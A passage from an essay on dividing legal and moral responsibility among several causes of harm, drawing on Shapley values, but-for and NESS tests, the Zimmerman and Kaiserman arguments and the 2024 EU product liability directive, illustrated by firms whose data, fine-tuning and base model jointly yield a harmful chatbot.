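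Their main example is an English case from 2001. A bank employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. It assigned 25% of the responsibility for the amputation to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust. The bank therefore owed £81,947 (£53,945 for the fall plus £28,002 for its share of the amputation), and the trust owed £84,006.

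If the court had skipped the first step and applied the same percentages to the whole sum, the trust would have owed about £124,465. That is more than all the harm it had any part in causing. Causation therefore limits what fault can do. In Ferey and Dehez's model, everyone pays at least the damage they would have caused alone and at most the damage that would not have occurred without them. For the three firms, these limits in millions of dollars are:

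| Firm | Limits in Case 1 | Limits in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | 0 to 40 | 10 to 40 |
| Fine-tuning firm | 0 to 40 | 0 to 30 |
| Base-model developer | 0 to 40 | 0 to 20 |

The upper limits are the but-for reductions. In Case 1 they rule out nothing, and the whole division depends on fault.

Ferey and Dehez conclude that the two-step method follows the logic of the weighted Shapley value. They are right, but the match shows less than it seems to, because in cases with this structure every division within the limits is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. If a court's award fits the formula, we can conclude that the court respected the limits, but not that it chose the right weights.

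No division can satisfy both limits when either of two causes would have produced the full harm alone. Suppose two suppliers sold contaminated datasets, and either dataset alone would have caused the same $40 million of harm. The lower limit on each supplier's payment would be $40 million, because it would have caused that much alone, and the upper limit would be zero, because the harm would have occurred without it. The ordinary Shapley value still assigns each supplier $20 million. According to Sebok's *Damages*, a later part of the Restatement makes both wrongdoers in such cases liable for all or part of the damages.

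### Incentives for several injurers

Economists often judge a liability rule by whether it leads people to take the right precautions. Lando and Schweizer use this standard to compare the but-for test, NESS and the Shapley value. In their main example, two firms can pollute a river, and each would have to spend 49 to avoid doing so. The table shows the value of the fish that die:

| | Firm B pollutes | Firm B takes care |
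|---|---|---|
| Firm A pollutes | 100 | 70 |
| Firm A takes care | 70 | 0 |

Both firms should take care, because spending a total of 98 on prevention saves fish worth 100. But under the but-for test, each firm owes only 100 − 70 = 30 when both pollute. If each expects the other to pollute, both will pollute and the fish will die, because paying 30 costs each firm less than spending 49 on prevention.

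Under the Shapley value, each firm pays 50, the average of the 70 in losses it would cause alone and the 30 it adds when the other also pollutes. Each would therefore rather spend 49 on taking care. Under NESS, both firms are causes of the whole loss, so the owner of the fish can recover all 100. However the firms divide that sum, at least one of them pays 50 or more and would rather take care. The other would then be the only polluter and would owe 70, so it would take care too.

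Lando and Schweizer prove a general version of this result for people who act at the same time. If careful people owe nothing and the careless ones together pay for the whole additional loss, no outcome with inefficient precautions is stable. The but-for test can fail when the separate but-for amounts add up to less than the loss. For example, if two contaminated datasets are each sufficient to cause the loss, neither supplier would owe anything. This problem does not arise in Case 1, where the but-for amounts add up to three times the loss.

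The two better rules can still differ on who should pay. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a deadly drug by mistake and a nurse who carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets sicker without treatment. Under NESS, the nurse is liable for the lost health and the doctor for nothing, because the patient would have gone untreated whatever the doctor had prescribed. If the harm from death is 10 and from the lost health 1, the Shapley value is 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse, whose mistake saved a life. Since the total loss is only 1, Lando and Schweizer would have the doctor pay 1 and the nurse nothing. They prefer the Shapley value partly because it takes such benefits into account, though they found no real cases like this.

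More than one division of the loss can create good incentives. In the river example, a split of 70 and 30 works as well as an equal one, provided the two amounts cover the loss. Lando and Schweizer also warn that holding firms liable for harm they contributed little to could be unfair or discourage useful activity. For successive injuries, Ferey and Dehez report that under some economic models wrongdoers must together pay more than the total loss. In the English case, the bank might have to pay for everything while the hospital trust also pays for the amputation, for a total of £277,961. Ferey and Dehez regard this as a conflict between incentives and fairness.

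### Does responsibility have a fixed total?

Damages have a total because the victims lost a definite amount. Moral responsibility may not have a total. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that it is misleading to speak of people sharing responsibility, because it suggests that each additional person leaves less for the others.

Suppose a supplier knowingly sells a developer a dataset of dangerous medical advice that is enough by itself to make a chatbot harmful. Unknown to this supplier, another firm sells the developer a second dataset that would also have been enough. The Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility both cut the first supplier's share in half because of the second dataset. But the first supplier made the same choice, knew the same facts and contributed the same material as it would have without the second firm, so it is hard to see why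 its responsibility should fall by half.

Case 1 is less clear, because no firm's choice was enough to cause the harm, which might suggest that each firm is only partly responsible. Zimmerman rejected this too, since every cause depends on other conditions. A bullet kills only if nothing stands in its way, but a clear path does not make the shooter less responsible. One could reply that a clear path is a normal background condition, unlike another firm's harmful choice.

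Even if this reply is right, a firm is less responsible because its own choice contributed little, not because others are guilty. The data supplier would be just as responsible if an unforeseeable software fault, rather than another firm's decision, had produced the harmful objective. A fine-tuning firm therefore can't clear itself by proving that the data had a larger causal share, and it's possible that both firms deserve severe blame or that neither does.

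There is still a good case for dividing liability. Kaiserman argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should repair the losses they wrongfully cause. It seems unfair for a firm with a minor part in the harm to pay for all of it because the others have gone bankrupt. But under Kaiserman's proposal, the victims, who did nothing wrong, would bear the unpaid shares instead. Applying his measure of contribution to Case 1 also requires further assumptions.

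Joint and several liability followed by contribution is a reasonable compromise. The victims receive the full sum, and the firms divide it among themselves as far as they can pay. The resulting percentages set each firm's share of the payment, and we should not read them as measurements of blame.

### Foreseeability, control and the cost of prevention

Most accounts of criminal and tort law divide causation into two parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. Only the first, "cause in fact," is really about causation. The second limits which consequences a person must answer for, often to those the person could have foreseen.

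The three firms differ in what they could foresee, even where their causal shares are equal. In Case 1, the data supplier could have trained a small model on its dataset with the reference objective and found no harmful answers. The base-model developer could have tested the large network with clean data and found none either. The harm appears only when all three factors are present, and the fine-tuning firm combined them. In Case 2, the supplier's test would have shown a 10% rate of harmful answers. A supplier might also have reason to expect harm without testing, for example if it had read the research on emergent misalignment.

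Control matters for similar reasons. The fine-tuning firm could test the finished chatbot, delay its release or withdraw it. The data supplier may have had no say over how its customers used the dataset, but it could have warned them about the contents. If it did, and the fine-tuning firm ignored the warning, the causal table would be the same, but the case for blaming that firm would be much stronger.

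The cost of prevention can even override causal shares. Lando and Schweizer define due care as the precautions that minimize the total cost of precautions and harm. Suppose that in Case 1 it would cost $1 million to change the objective, $5 million to clean the data and $20 million to use a smaller network. Any one of these changes would prevent the $40 million of harm, so due care requires only the cheapest one, changing the objective. Only the fine-tuning firm has failed to take due care, and under a negligence rule it would pay for all the harm, even though its Shapley share is one third.

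If changing the objective cost $10 million instead, the data supplier would be the one at fault, even though the causes would be the same. This assumes that the firms know the costs and can tell who should act. Where they can't, it may be fairer to expect some precautions from all of them.

### AI supply chains under EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products for products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Software now explicitly counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after release. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

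The fine-tuning firm would be the chatbot's manufacturer. It is liable for a defective chatbot even if the defect came from a component it integrated. The base-model developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a software component, but only if the base model was itself defective and made the chatbot defective. A large network that is safe with other data and objectives may not be defective. The developer could then owe nothing in Case 1, despite being a but-for cause with a third of the Shapley value.

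A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the manufacturer's instructions. In Case 1, the developer could try to attribute the defect to the fine-tuning firm's objective. But the directive has no rule for deciding what a defect is "attributable" to when several choices were necessary to produce it. If the fine-tuning firm had instead substantially modified a finished chatbot outside the original manufacturer's control, the firm would itself count as a manufacturer, but could avoid liability by proving that the defect was related to a part its modification had not affected.

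The data supplier's position is less certain, because the directive's articles do not mention training data. A component can be any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. Courts may have to decide whether that covers a dataset that shaped the model's parameters but is not part of the software people use. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude the developers of some base models from liability.

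Under these rules, control matters more than foreseeability, which has a limited role. A firm is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. Proving that the firm itself didn't know is not enough. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for defects that arise after release, but it can be if they are caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within its control.

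A person injured by a chatbot would not have to train eight models to win compensation. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that the defect or link exists unless the defendant proves otherwise. The covered harms are death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes at all. Altering a picture of Barack Obama so that he appears to be a white man would not be a covered harm on its own.

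When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A firm cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's act also contributed, although the victim's own fault may reduce it. A firm that has paid can seek repayment from the others under national law, but customers of small software suppliers can agree by contract to give up this right against them. The directive contains no formula for dividing the compensation among the firms, so their final shares will depend on the law of each member state.
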